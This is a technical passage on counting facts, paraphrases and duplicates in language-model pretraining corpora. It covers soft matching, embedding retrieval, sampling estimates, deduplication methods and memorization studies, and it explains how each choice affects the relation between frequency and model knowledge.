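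The last number is well below the 85.4 percent that medium Llama achieved on facts with at least 1,024 sentences. The formula doesn't reach 85 percent until about three million sentences, far more than most facts can have in a corpus of five billion tokens. The rare facts dominate the fit because there are so many of them. Either accuracy rises faster at high counts than this curve does, or the frequent facts are easier for other reasons, such as having fewer plausible wrong answers.

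For facts with no matching sentence, the curve gives a 12 percent chance of a correct answer. Some of these answers are lucky guesses, since the model only has to choose from a list, and some are educated guesses based on related facts. Others may come from statements that the program missed, such as when one sentence names the subject and the next uses "it" and gives the answer. A researcher could find out how many by searching for these facts again within whole paragraphs, then comparing the model's accuracy on those that now have a match with its accuracy on those that still have none.

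## Counting concepts and paraphrases

Helsinki and Finland are fairly easy to count together because both have names. Many things a model learns about have several names, or none. A search for "subway" misses articles about the Paris metro, but an alias list solves this because there are only a few words for an underground railway.

Whole claims are harder to count because two sentences can make nearly the same claim with no words in common, as in "Smoking causes lung cancer" and "Cigarettes give people tumours in their airways". A text can also describe a concept without naming it. "Prices rose for the third month in a row" is about inflation, and nobody can list every sentence that describes rising prices.

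In a multilingual corpus, exact search for English names undercounts some facts more than others. "Paris est la capitale de la France" contains both names an English search would look for, so it counts as a co-occurrence. The equivalent Finnish sentence about Helsinki doesn't, because Finland is "Suomi" in Finnish. Translating the search terms fixes the undercount, but it makes sense to report the count for each language separately, since a Finnish sentence may help a model less with an English prompt than an English sentence would.

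People also tend not to mention what everyone knows. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, cite a finding that "green banana" appears 332 percent more often than "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. Writers mention a banana's color mainly when it's unusual, so a count of "yellow banana" is a poor measure of how much text about yellow bananas a model has processed.

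### Commonsense relations

Merullo and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their study to eight commonsense relations, such as the outside color of a fruit. In OLMo 7B, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.42 for these relations, compared with 0.82 for the factual ones. They suspect that the counts partly explain the gap. One relation pairs a task with the type of person who does it, such as "researching history" with "historian". Few texts contain that exact phrase, but a model can learn what historians do from any text about a historian working in an archive. Co-occurrence seems a better measure for pairs such as "coconut" and "brown".

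Some associations don't fit the method. Merullo and colleagues point out that language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". It's unclear which pair of words a researcher should count.

If counting errors alone explained the drop from 0.82 to 0.42, only about a quarter of the variance in the commonsense log counts would reflect true exposure. This is because random errors in the log counts multiply a correlation by the square root of the share of their variance that is real, and $(0.42/0.82)^2 \approx 0.26$. That much error is plausible for phrases like "researching history", but less so for fruit. The drop could also be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.42 runs from about −0.40 to 0.87 for eight independent points.

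### Soft matching

Soft matching, the smallest step beyond exact string matching, looks for a short phrase but also accepts words with similar meanings. It relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the words are unrelated.

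Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMatcha*, built a search tool on this idea. A search for "homemade bombs" has three steps:

1. The program compares each word of the query with every word in its vocabulary and keeps those above a similarity threshold. For "homemade" it keeps "home-made", and for "bombs" it keeps "grenades" and "missiles".
2. It looks up the kept words in an inverted index and merges their positions into one list for each word of the query. Suppose the first list is 12, 57 and 90, and the second is 13, 40 and 91.
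3. It subtracts one from every position in the second list, which gives 12, 39 and 90, and keeps the numbers that are on both lists. There are matches at positions 12 and 90.

Comparing embeddings is slow, but it involves only the vocabulary, so searching the 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia takes about a tenth of a second. An exact search for "homemade bombs" in English Wikipedia found 107 matches, and a soft search with a threshold of 0.55 found 1,473. In Japanese Wikipedia, the count for the equivalent phrase rose only from 27 to 42. Soft matching can therefore raise one count by a factor of about 14 and another by less than two, although these two searches used different embeddings and thresholds.

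Words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. A soft search for "John was born in" therefore also matches "Henry, died in" in a passage about an emperor's death in 1125. Such matches would make a count of birthplaces unreliable. When counting facts, it's safer to require exact names and apply soft matching only to the words between them. Rare names are a problem either way, because the program ignores words outside its vocabulary.

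*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) extended the method to 1.4 trillion tokens and to phrases with added or missing words. It builds candidate phrases one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It then appends words similar to "gold" to the remaining candidates, drops the combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". A suffix array makes each check fast.

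For phrases of the same length, the similarity between a query and a match is

$$1 - \log_{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of the words in position $i$. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85. The two terms of the sum are then 29.2 and 3.0, and the phrases "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62. The worst-matching word largely determines the result, but the others still lower it slightly. Each added or missing word reduces the similarity further, by less for words like "the" than for informative ones.

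These are some of the results for "olympics gold medalist" in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages:

| Phrase | Similarity to the query | Occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |
| paralympics gold medalist | 65.6% | 196 |

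The four phrases that mean the same thing occur 119,616 times in total, and the exact query accounts for 0.7 percent of that. No threshold selects exactly these four, because "olympics silver medalist" ranks above "olympic gold medallist". This hardly matters here, because 500 wrong matches make little difference to a total of about 120,000, but it would matter a lot to someone counting silver medalists.

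Yoneda and colleagues designed their tool for searching, which limits its use for counting. In their tests, it returned only the 20 most similar phrases, and about 90 percent of queries filled that list. Adding up the occurrences on a full list gives too low a count if there were more matches. Queries can have at most 12 tokens, and because the tool compares single words, it can't match "U.S." with "United States". Building the index took 54 hours and 21.6 terabytes of storage, and anyone studying Pythia or OLMo 2 would need to build another for that model's pretraining corpus.

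Precision depends on how the researcher defines the content, as one example from Yoneda and colleagues shows. They searched FineWeb-Edu for questions from seven benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft search flagged another 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be correct matches, a precision of 81 percent. For 11 of the 29, however, the corpus contained the same problem with different numbers. If a researcher wants to know how often the model processed a particular question, only 18 matches are correct and the precision is 50 percent.

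### Setting the threshold

Deguchi and colleagues repeated their English bomb search with ten thresholds. They found 107 matches at 0.9, 381 at 0.6, 1,839 at 0.5, 34,766 at 0.4 and 183,202 at 0.3. By 0.2, the matches included "mixing test" and "authentic scale". At 0.1 there were 505 million matches, about one for every seven positions in Wikipedia.

A researcher can't read the right threshold off these numbers, but she can label a sample of matches by hand:

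1. Run the search with a low threshold and sort the matches into bands by similarity.
2. Draw about 100 random matches from each band, or take all of them if there are fewer.
3. Decide for each match whether it's really an instance of the concept, without knowing how the model performed on that concept.
4. Multiply the number of matches in each band by the share that are correct, and add up the results.

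The match counts below come from Deguchi and colleagues, but the shares are invented. There were no matches between 0.7 and 0.8.

| Similarity | Matches | Share correct | Estimated correct matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 1 | 107 | 100% | 107 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 152 | 95% | 144 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 122 | 60% | 73 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1,458 | 20% | 292 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 32,927 | 1% | 329 |
| Total | 34,766 | | 945 |

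If the true count is 945, a threshold of 0.6 undercounts by a factor of 2.5 and a threshold of 0.5 overcounts by a factor of almost 2. Adding up the bands avoids both errors.

The lowest band contributes the most to the count, but its estimate is the least certain. If one of 100 labeled matches is correct, the true share could be from 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so the band could contain from fewer than ten to nearly 1,800 correct matches. She can label more matches from this band, or leave it out and say that the count covers only phrases with a similarity of at least 0.5. Making the same choice for every concept keeps the counts comparable.

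A threshold that works for one concept may be wrong for another, so each concept, or at least each type of concept, needs its own labels. Each embedding also needs its own threshold. When Deguchi and colleagues used embeddings from the language model BERT with a threshold of 0.6, their search for "homemade bombs" also found "makeshift bomb" and "improvised bomb".

Labeling matches won't uncover texts that the search missed at every threshold. For example, a two-word query can't match "improvised explosive device" at any threshold. To measure how common such misses are, the researcher needs texts about the concept that she found another way, as she does to estimate recall for an entity.

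### Retrieving passages by meaning

Passage retrieval compares whole passages instead of single words, so a search for inflation can find "Prices rose for the third month in a row." A program splits the corpus into passages and uses a neural network to turn each one into a single embedding. It then embeds the query the same way and counts the passages whose similarity to the query is above a threshold. With a multilingual embedding model, the search can also find passages in other languages.

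Embedding search tends to find texts on the same subject rather than texts that express the same idea. When Deguchi and colleagues tried it for "homemade bombs", the top results included an article about a nuclear bomb, and the equivalent Japanese search found an article about fireworks. A long passage gets only one embedding, so a single relevant sentence in it may have little effect. To save time, search programs usually retrieve a fixed number of the nearest passages and may miss some, but a count requires every passage above a similarity threshold. The researcher has to choose that threshold with labeled samples, as for soft matching.

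Zotos and colleagues avoided a threshold because they expected the best value to differ between subjects and even between questions. They wanted to know whether the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is usually the option that a corpus covers most. For options such as Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, their program works as follows:

1. It combines the options into one query, "Paris Tallinn Antananarivo", without the question.
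2. It retrieves the five passages in the corpus that are most similar to this query.
3. It assigns each passage to the option that it resembles most.
4. An option's prevalence is its share of the five passages, so if three of them are closest to Paris, Paris scores 0.6.

On four sets of science questions, always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia gave the right answer 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points more often than guessing. The same method had no consistent advantage with a larger and more varied corpus of news, forum posts and other texts.

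Zotos and colleagues then tested whether people recognize prevalent terms more. They showed 106 English speakers the answer options without the question and asked which term the most people would know. They calculated 16 correlations between prevalence and recognizability, varying the question set, the source of wrong answers and the way questions were chosen. All 16 were negative, although only six were statistically significant and the strongest was −0.28. They suggest that people write less about things that everyone knows, such as the fact that bananas are yellow.

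The scoring method may offer a simpler explanation. One of the paper's examples is a question with the options "cone", "fovea" and "choroid", which are all parts of the eye. Most people know the word "cone" from traffic cones and ice cream. But the five passages most similar to all three words together will probably be about eyes, so the many passages about other cones don't affect the score.

Prevalence in this sense only ranks an option against the others in the same question, so it isn't a frequency. With five passages, it can take just six values, and a term with 100,000 relevant passages in the corpus can have the same score as one with 100. The score also changes a lot with the query. When Zotos and colleagues added the question to the query, the correct answer was the most prevalent option for 68.7 percent of the questions in one set, up from 34.0 percent. For research on pretraining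 frequency, a count of passages with a labeled threshold is more useful, even though it takes more work.

### Classifying a random sample

A language model can classify whether a document contains a concept, even if the text never names it. Running a model on billions of documents is usually too expensive, so researchers can classify a random sample and multiply the fraction that contains the concept by the total number of documents.

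Suppose a concept appears in 1 of every 100,000 documents, and a researcher classifies a random sample of 1 million. She can expect to find 10 documents with the concept. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, or 32 percent of the expected number. If she finds 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is 4.8 to 18.4. If the sample came from OLMo-mix-1124, which has 3.08 billion documents, each sampled document represents 3,080. Her estimate for the whole corpus is then 30,800 documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15,000 to 57,000.

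On a base-10 log scale, the standard error is only about 0.14, which is small if the concepts in the study range from thousands of documents to hundreds of millions. Reducing it is expensive. For a concept with frequency $p$, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ requires a sample of about

$$n = \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

documents. An error of 10 percent would take 10 million documents in this example. Sampling doesn't work at all for most individual facts. If a fact appears in 1,000 documents of OLMo-mix-1124, there is a 72 percent chance that a sample of 1 million contains none of them.

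The classifier's mistakes can be much worse than the sampling error. Suppose it finds 9 of the 10 real documents in the sample but also wrongly flags 1 in every 10,000 documents without the concept, which adds 100 false matches. The 109 matches give an estimate of 336,000 documents for the corpus, 11 times too high. Nearly all the matches for a concept 100 times rarer would be false too. It would get almost the same estimate, so the estimates would be little use for comparing rare concepts.

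A person can read 109 documents in an afternoon and remove the false matches, but it's harder to find the documents that the classifier missed. In this example there is only one among almost a million, so a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly not include it. The classifier therefore has to be tested on documents already known to contain the concept, preferably including some that don't name it.

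A keyword search can make sampling more efficient. Suppose a loose search finds 10 million documents, which contain 80 percent of the real instances. The researcher classifies 100,000 of these and 1 million from the rest of the corpus, then estimates the total for each part separately and adds the two. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the standard error falls from 32 to 15 percent with only a tenth more documents. Most of the remaining error comes from the documents that the search didn't find. Leaving them out would make the result look more precise, but the estimate would be 20 percent too low.

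### Is a paraphrase worth as much as a repetition?

All these methods count each paraphrase the same as an exact repetition. Experiments with controlled training data suggest that this is often wrong. The best-known are by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained language models on biographies of invented people, giving details such as birthplace, university and employer. In one version of the data, each person had a single biography, which the model processed many times. In another, each person had several biographies with the same facts in different words or a different order. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

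Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text but answered few questions about the people in the test, while models trained on varied biographies answered most of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried to read the facts from the models' hidden states with linear classifiers. After training on varied biographies, they could often do this at the person's name, but after training on single biographies, they tended to succeed only later in the text. Linear relational embeddings start from the hidden state at the subject's name, so two facts with the same exposure could have different causality scores because one of them always appeared in the same words.

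Later experiments also found this advantage but showed that it has limits. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. After training on the repeated sentence, the model often answered new questions approximately correctly, but fewer of its answers were strictly correct.

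*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) finds that repeating the original text helped only up to about 20 exposures, after which performance leveled off and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures, but only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion.

Batch size may also matter. According to the same paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found gains from paraphrasing with batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, but paraphrasing made factual learning worse in another experiment with batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Pythia's batches were half the size of those in the second experiment, but over 40 times the size of those in the first. The biography results may therefore overstate how much varied wording helps in ordinary pretraining.

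What a model learns from a fact also depends on how the other facts in its training data are written. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tests models on 300 facts that appeared in training only as statements. The researchers rewrote some of the other facts in forms that request the answer, then measured how often the model could supply the 300 answers when the prompt was a list:

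| Other facts in the training data | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| All written as statements | 0.0% |
| 1% written as requests | 12.2% |
| 5% written as requests | 38.1% |
| 20% written as requests | 74.4% |
| 5% written as paraphrased statements | 0.3% |

In every row, the 300 facts appeared only as statements, so differences in how often they occurred can't explain these results. In the last row, more ways of stating the other facts hardly helped, so variety alone isn't enough. Counting how often one fact appears can't capture this effect, because the difference comes from the text about other facts. In a real corpus, quiz pages and lists might help a model retrieve facts it has processed only in ordinary prose.

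Merullo and colleagues didn't test whether the wording of facts affects linear representations. They speculate that it has little effect, partly because co-occurrence counts already predict causality so well. But common facts usually appear in more wordings than rare ones, so the counts would also correlate highly with causality if the variety of wordings were what mattered.

A researcher can look for an effect by splitting the count in two, as with document frequency and burstiness:

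$$\log(\text{instances}) = \log(\text{distinct wordings}) + \log(\text{instances per wording})$$

If repetitions and paraphrases contribute equally, the two terms should have equal coefficients when she uses them to predict causality scores. If only the first term improves the prediction, extra copies of the same sentence add nothing. To count distinct wordings, she first has to decide when near-duplicates count as the same wording. Batch Search records the position of every match, so she can retrieve the surrounding text for the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied and run this test without training a new model.

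## Duplicates, mixtures and the text the model was trained on

Most developers remove duplicate text before training, so a count on the raw corpus can be a thousand times higher than the model's exposure. If the developers left the duplicates in, a count on a deduplicated corpus will be too low. A researcher needs the version of the corpus that the model was trained on, and a public index may cover a different one.

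### How developers remove duplicates

Exact deduplication removes documents that are identical to an earlier one. A program calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every character, for each document and keeps only the first document with each hash. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a copy with a new date at the top is kept. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that Dolma's developers used exact deduplication on whole documents and on paragraphs.

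*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), by Katherine Lee and colleagues, describes a method that also finds copies inside otherwise different documents. The method uses a suffix array to find any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document, and deletes the repeats. Two people rarely write the same 50 tokens in a row unless one is copying or both are quoting.

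To find near-duplicates, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which compares the sets of n-grams in two documents. If $A$ and $B$ are these sets, the Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams in both divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A program can't calculate $J$ for every pair among billions of documents. MinHash avoids this in four steps:

1. A hash function gives every n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document.
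2. Of all the n-grams in $A$ or $B$, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents keep the same number only if that n-gram is in both, so the probability of a match is $J$.
3. The program repeats this with, say, 200 hash functions and divides the 200 results into 20 bands of 10.
4. It compares two documents only if they agree on a whole band. The probability of this is $1-(1-J^{10})^{20}$, which is 2 percent for $J=0.5$, 90 percent for $J=0.8$ and over 99.9 percent for $J=0.9$.

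The similarity $J$ depends on the length of the n-grams and of the document. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word page with 88 different 13-word sequences replaces 13 of them. The two versions then share 75 of 101 sequences, so $J$ is 0.74. The same change in a 1,000-word page gives $J=0.97$. The developers of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, removed documents with a similarity above 0.8 on 13-grams, a threshold that would remove the edited copy of the long page but keep that of the short one. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, report that this step removed 49.6 percent of RedPajama's bytes.

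SimHash, an alternative to MinHash, turns each document into a number, so that similar documents get numbers that differ in only a few binary digits. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes its use on web text in many languages. On average it flagged about 0.7 percent of the documents, but some of the long ones were false positives, because long documents tend to contain similar mixtures of n-grams. The developers therefore stopped using it on documents longer than 6,000 characters and looked for long shared strings instead. They found that about 22 percent of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated.

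Semantic deduplication compares embeddings and removes documents that are too close to another in meaning, even if they share few words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded about 190 million educational web pages and drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million. The average distance from a page to its nearest neighbor shrank as the samples grew, and beyond about 10 million pages it shrank much faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. Deduplication with a fixed threshold therefore removes a larger share of a larger corpus.

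### One passage in several versions of a corpus

Suppose a passage of 100 words has 1,000 exact copies and 200 edited copies, each with a different one-word change. The copies could be pages that contain nothing else, or quotations in 1,200 unrelated articles. For simplicity, each word is one token and the near-duplicate filter compares 5-grams, so an edited page is about 90 percent similar to the original.

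| Version of the corpus | Whole pages: exact copies | Whole pages: all copies | Quotations: exact copies | Quotations: all copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After exact document deduplication | 1 | 201 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After near-duplicate document removal | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After removal of repeated 50-token strings | 0 or 1 | At most 1, plus fragments | 0 or 1 | At most 1, plus fragments |

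Exact deduplication makes an exact search much less reliable for the whole pages. On the raw corpus, the search finds 1,000 of 1,200 copies. After exact deduplication, it finds 1 of 201, because nearly all the remaining pages are edited versions. Near-duplicate removal leaves one page. If the program picks that page at random from the 1,200, there is a 1 in 6 chance that it's an edited version. In that case, the exact count is zero even though the model trained on the passage.

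Document deduplication doesn't affect the quotations, because the articles around them are different, but removing repeated 50-token strings does. Changing one word in a 100-token passage always leaves an unbroken run of at least 50 tokens, so the program cuts text from the edited copies too. Two changes can prevent this if they leave no unbroken run of 50 tokens.

### Why deduplication changes the order

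Deduplication removes a larger share of the copies of some items than of others, so it shifts their points on a log axis by different distances. This happens because the copies are concentrated in a small part of the corpus. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that Lee and colleagues found a power law, in which a small proportion of the text has a very large number of copies and the numbers fall off quickly after that. Its example of heavily copied text is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.

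These invented counts show what can happen to the order of four items:

| Item | Raw corpus | After deduplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence in a standard cookie notice | 200,000 | 50 |
| Line from a famous speech | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Population of a town | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Melting point of a compound | 800 | 700 |

The cookie notice falls from first place to last, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. The famous line keeps more of its copies because many different articles quote it. Something similar seems to happen in real corpora. DCLM-baseline, the filtered web text that makes up most of OLMo-mix-1124, had already been deduplicated. Nik Khah still found a median of 1,192 exact copies for twelve famous lines in OLMo-mix-1124, while sentences from the middle of novels had medians in the tens.

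Near-duplicate removal can also delete facts. Shilov and colleagues found a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow almost the same template and differ only in the name and a few details. A filter that treats two of these articles as near-duplicates removes the facts about one of the communes. A researcher who deduplicates her own matches should therefore check that the names match as well as the surrounding text.

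### What copies do to a model

The early evidence is about verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces its training text word for word. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated text output memorized text ten times less often. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used duplicate counts in the Pile and found that memorization increases with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) also describes the relationship as superlinear and reports that text with few copies is seldom memorized.

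These studies relied on copies already in the corpus, and text with many copies differs from other text in other ways. For example, it may be easier to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They first removed 7,540 documents from DCLM-baseline that matched the texts they planned to insert, so that the number of copies was known. They then inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

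Memorization increased with the number of copies, and the larger models memorized text after fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. This suggests that anyone comparing models should divide the count by the number of training tokens. For example, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as 80 copies in 500 billion. Within a single model, dividing doesn't change correlations.

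The number of copies needed for a detectable effect also depends on the test. When the training data contained four copies of Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on them, meaning that it predicted them better. A test of whether it could reproduce the passages showed a difference only from 16 copies. For some sets of test questions, a single copy raised the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens.

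Nik Khah found much weaker effects in OLMo 2 1B. He used the model's loss to distinguish sentences in its training data from sentences that weren't, most of which were the same sentences with one word changed:

| Sentences | Exact copies | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the middle of novels | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of novels | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of novels | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
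| Famous lines | Median of 1,192 | 0.83 |

More copies made no clear difference below 1,000. Corpus size probably explains part of the contrast with Wei and colleagues' result, since four copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as about 156 copies in OLMo-mix-1124. The model was also smaller, and the texts were single sentences, whose loss is noisier. The high score for famous lines is hard to interpret because their fame may make them easier to predict.

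Controlled experiments also have to account for hidden copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts, with 1 to 128 exposures depending on the group. The researchers tested candidate excerpts on a model trained only on their main web corpus and dropped those it seemed to have already memorized.

### Fuzzy duplicates and mosaic memory

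An edited copy of a text often adds much of the memorization that an exact copy would. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model assembles a text from overlapping pieces of slightly different versions. In 2024, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted artificial 100-token sequences, then tested whether its loss distinguished these from new sequences. With ten exact copies, the AUROC was 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed, it was 0.87, and with 32 changed it was 0.68. With only a single copy, it was 0.59.

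Their 2026 paper measures the value of an edited copy directly. The researchers train one model on edited copies and others on different numbers of exact copies, then find the number of exact copies that gives the same AUROC. Dividing this by the number of edited copies gives $\rho$, the value of one edited copy in exact copies. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older model trained on the Pile:

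| Change to the 100-token sequence | $\rho$ |
| --- | --- |
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Pieces rearranged so that 10% of token pairs change order | About 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters gave similar results for replaced tokens. The paraphrases that kept more of the original word sequences had a higher $\rho$, so shared wording probably explains most of their effect.

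A researcher who studies verbatim memorization can use these values as weights. If $\rho_i$ is the value of copy $i$, the effective number of copies is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \rho_i$$

For the passage with 1,000 exact copies and 200 edited ones, $C_{\text{eff}}$ is at most 1,200, which is only 0.08 higher on a base-10 log scale than the exact count. The difference can be much larger. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each in SlimPajama and searched for edited versions. They found about 4,000 more within 14 edits of each sequence on average, with a $\rho$ of 0.6 to 1. That gives an effective count of 3,400 to 5,000, or 0.5 to 0.7 higher on the log scale. (The number of edited versions is an extrapolation from 5 percent of the corpus.)

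SlimPajama had already been deduplicated at the document level. Deleting repeated 50-token strings as well would still leave each sequence with an average of 2,500 inexact copies, each within 20 edits of the original.

For correlations, the main problem is that some texts have many more edited copies than others. According to *Mosaic Memory*, almost 30 percent of the sequences with exact duplicates in the Pile also have at least one version with no more than four tokens changed, and 10 percent have as many such versions as exact copies. An exact count is nearly right for most of these sequences but misses about half the copies of others. Edited copies also affect the finding that models memorize some text that occurs only once. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* points out that the studies behind this finding counted only exact matches as duplicates, so some of the "unique" texts may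 have had edited copies.

### Should copies count?

Whether to count duplicates depends on what the researcher wants to predict. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* argues that the definition of "in the training data" should match the consequences that matter. Exact and edited copies both contribute to verbatim recall, so a count taken after deduplication would leave out the repetition that causes it. The number of distinct statements of a fact may better predict whether a model knows it, since varied wording can help the model use the fact in new contexts.

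Wei and colleagues compared models trained on exact copies of invented biographies with models trained on several paraphrases of each one. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked for other details. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. But a model trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, couldn't answer the original questions.

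Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that the answer also depends on the model. For 1,000 texts, they calculated the direction in which each text would change a model's weights, and compared it with the direction for a translation of the same text. In weak models, the two were often no more similar than for unrelated English texts. In stronger models, they were clearly more similar. If $q$ is this similarity for two texts with the same meaning, and a corpus has $n$ documents drawn evenly from $K$ meanings, the model gets about as much independent information as from

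$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + q(n-1)/K}$$

unrelated documents. With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, this is 5 million for $q=0.1$ and 1.7 million for $q=0.5$. A stronger model therefore gets less new information from the same corpus.

Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording matters much more than shared meaning, which seems to conflict with this. But they measured whether a model recognizes one exact sequence, while Kazdan and colleagues measured how its weights would change. Shilov and colleagues also used small, already pretrained models, and say that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently. The formula is a simplification. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognize paraphrases, so they tested redundancy with exact repeats, in models of up to 344 million parameters.

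### When the index doesn't match the training data

Infini-gram's index of the Pile covers the data for the standard Pythia models. These models were trained on only about 90 percent of that data, so multiplying a count by 0.90 gives the expected number of times the text appeared in training. For a text with 1,000 copies, the true number is probably close to 900. A text with a single copy has about a 10 percent chance of having been skipped, and checking the training batches is the only way to find out.

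No single multiplier works for the deduplicated models, because each text lost a different share of its copies. The researcher has to count copies in the deduplicated Pile and multiply by $300/207 = 1.45$, the number of passes these models made over its 207 billion tokens. Exposure can be lower or higher in a deduplicated model than in a standard one. For the passage with 1,000 exact copies, exposure in a standard model is about 900. In a deduplicated model, it is one or two if the copies are whole pages, but about 1,450 if they are quotations in different articles. The quotations all remain because Pythia's developers removed near-duplicates only at the level of documents.

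**Sources that the developers sample more than once.** Developers often repeat sources they consider good and use only part of others. If $C_j$ is the count in source $j$ and $w_j$ is the number of passes over it, the expected exposure is

$$E = \sum_j w_j C_j$$

In this invented example, the order of two facts changes:

| Source | Passes | Fact A | Fact B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia | 2 | 300 | 0 |
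| Web pages | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Scientific papers | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Count in the source files | | 1,350 | 1,400 |
| Exposure | | 1,150 | 700 |

This calculation requires a separate count for each source. If the index gives only a total, the researcher can estimate each source's share by looking up the sources of a few hundred randomly chosen matches.

The training files may already include the repeated copies of a source. The Pile's title describes it as an 800-gigabyte dataset, but the training set that Xu and colleagues indexed is 1.3 terabytes. Repeated sources are a likely reason. If so, multiplying a count by the number of passes would count the repeats twice. To check, a researcher can search for a dozen unusual sentences from one source. If nearly all of them appear three times, the files probably contain that source three times.

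If the model trains on the whole corpus the same number of times, every count must be multiplied by that number, which is 1.5 for OLMo 2 32B.

**Later training stages.** OLMo 2 trains on a second mix at the end of pretraining, and a fact that is rare in the first mix, OLMo-mix-1124, may be common in the second. Multiplying a count from the first mix therefore can't correct for the second. Nishida and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the last checkpoints from before the second stage. To measure exposure in the finished model, a researcher has to count in both mixes and add the counts.

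| Mismatch | Correction | Can it change a correlation within one model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Pythia skipped part of the Pile | Multiply by 0.90 | Only by chance, for rare text |
| Index covers the Pile, model trained on the deduplicated Pile | Count again in the deduplicated Pile, then multiply by 1.45 | Yes |
| Different numbers of passes over each source | Count by source and add the weighted counts | Yes |
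| Same number of passes over everything | Multiply by the number of passes | No, apart from chance in a partial pass |
| Later stage on other text | Use an earlier checkpoint, or count in both mixes | Yes |

### A test that the Pythia models make possible

Merullo and colleagues report a correlation between frequency and causality, but they don't also report it with duplicated text removed. Nishida and colleagues likewise give results for only one version of each corpus, so it's unclear how much deduplication would change either correlation.

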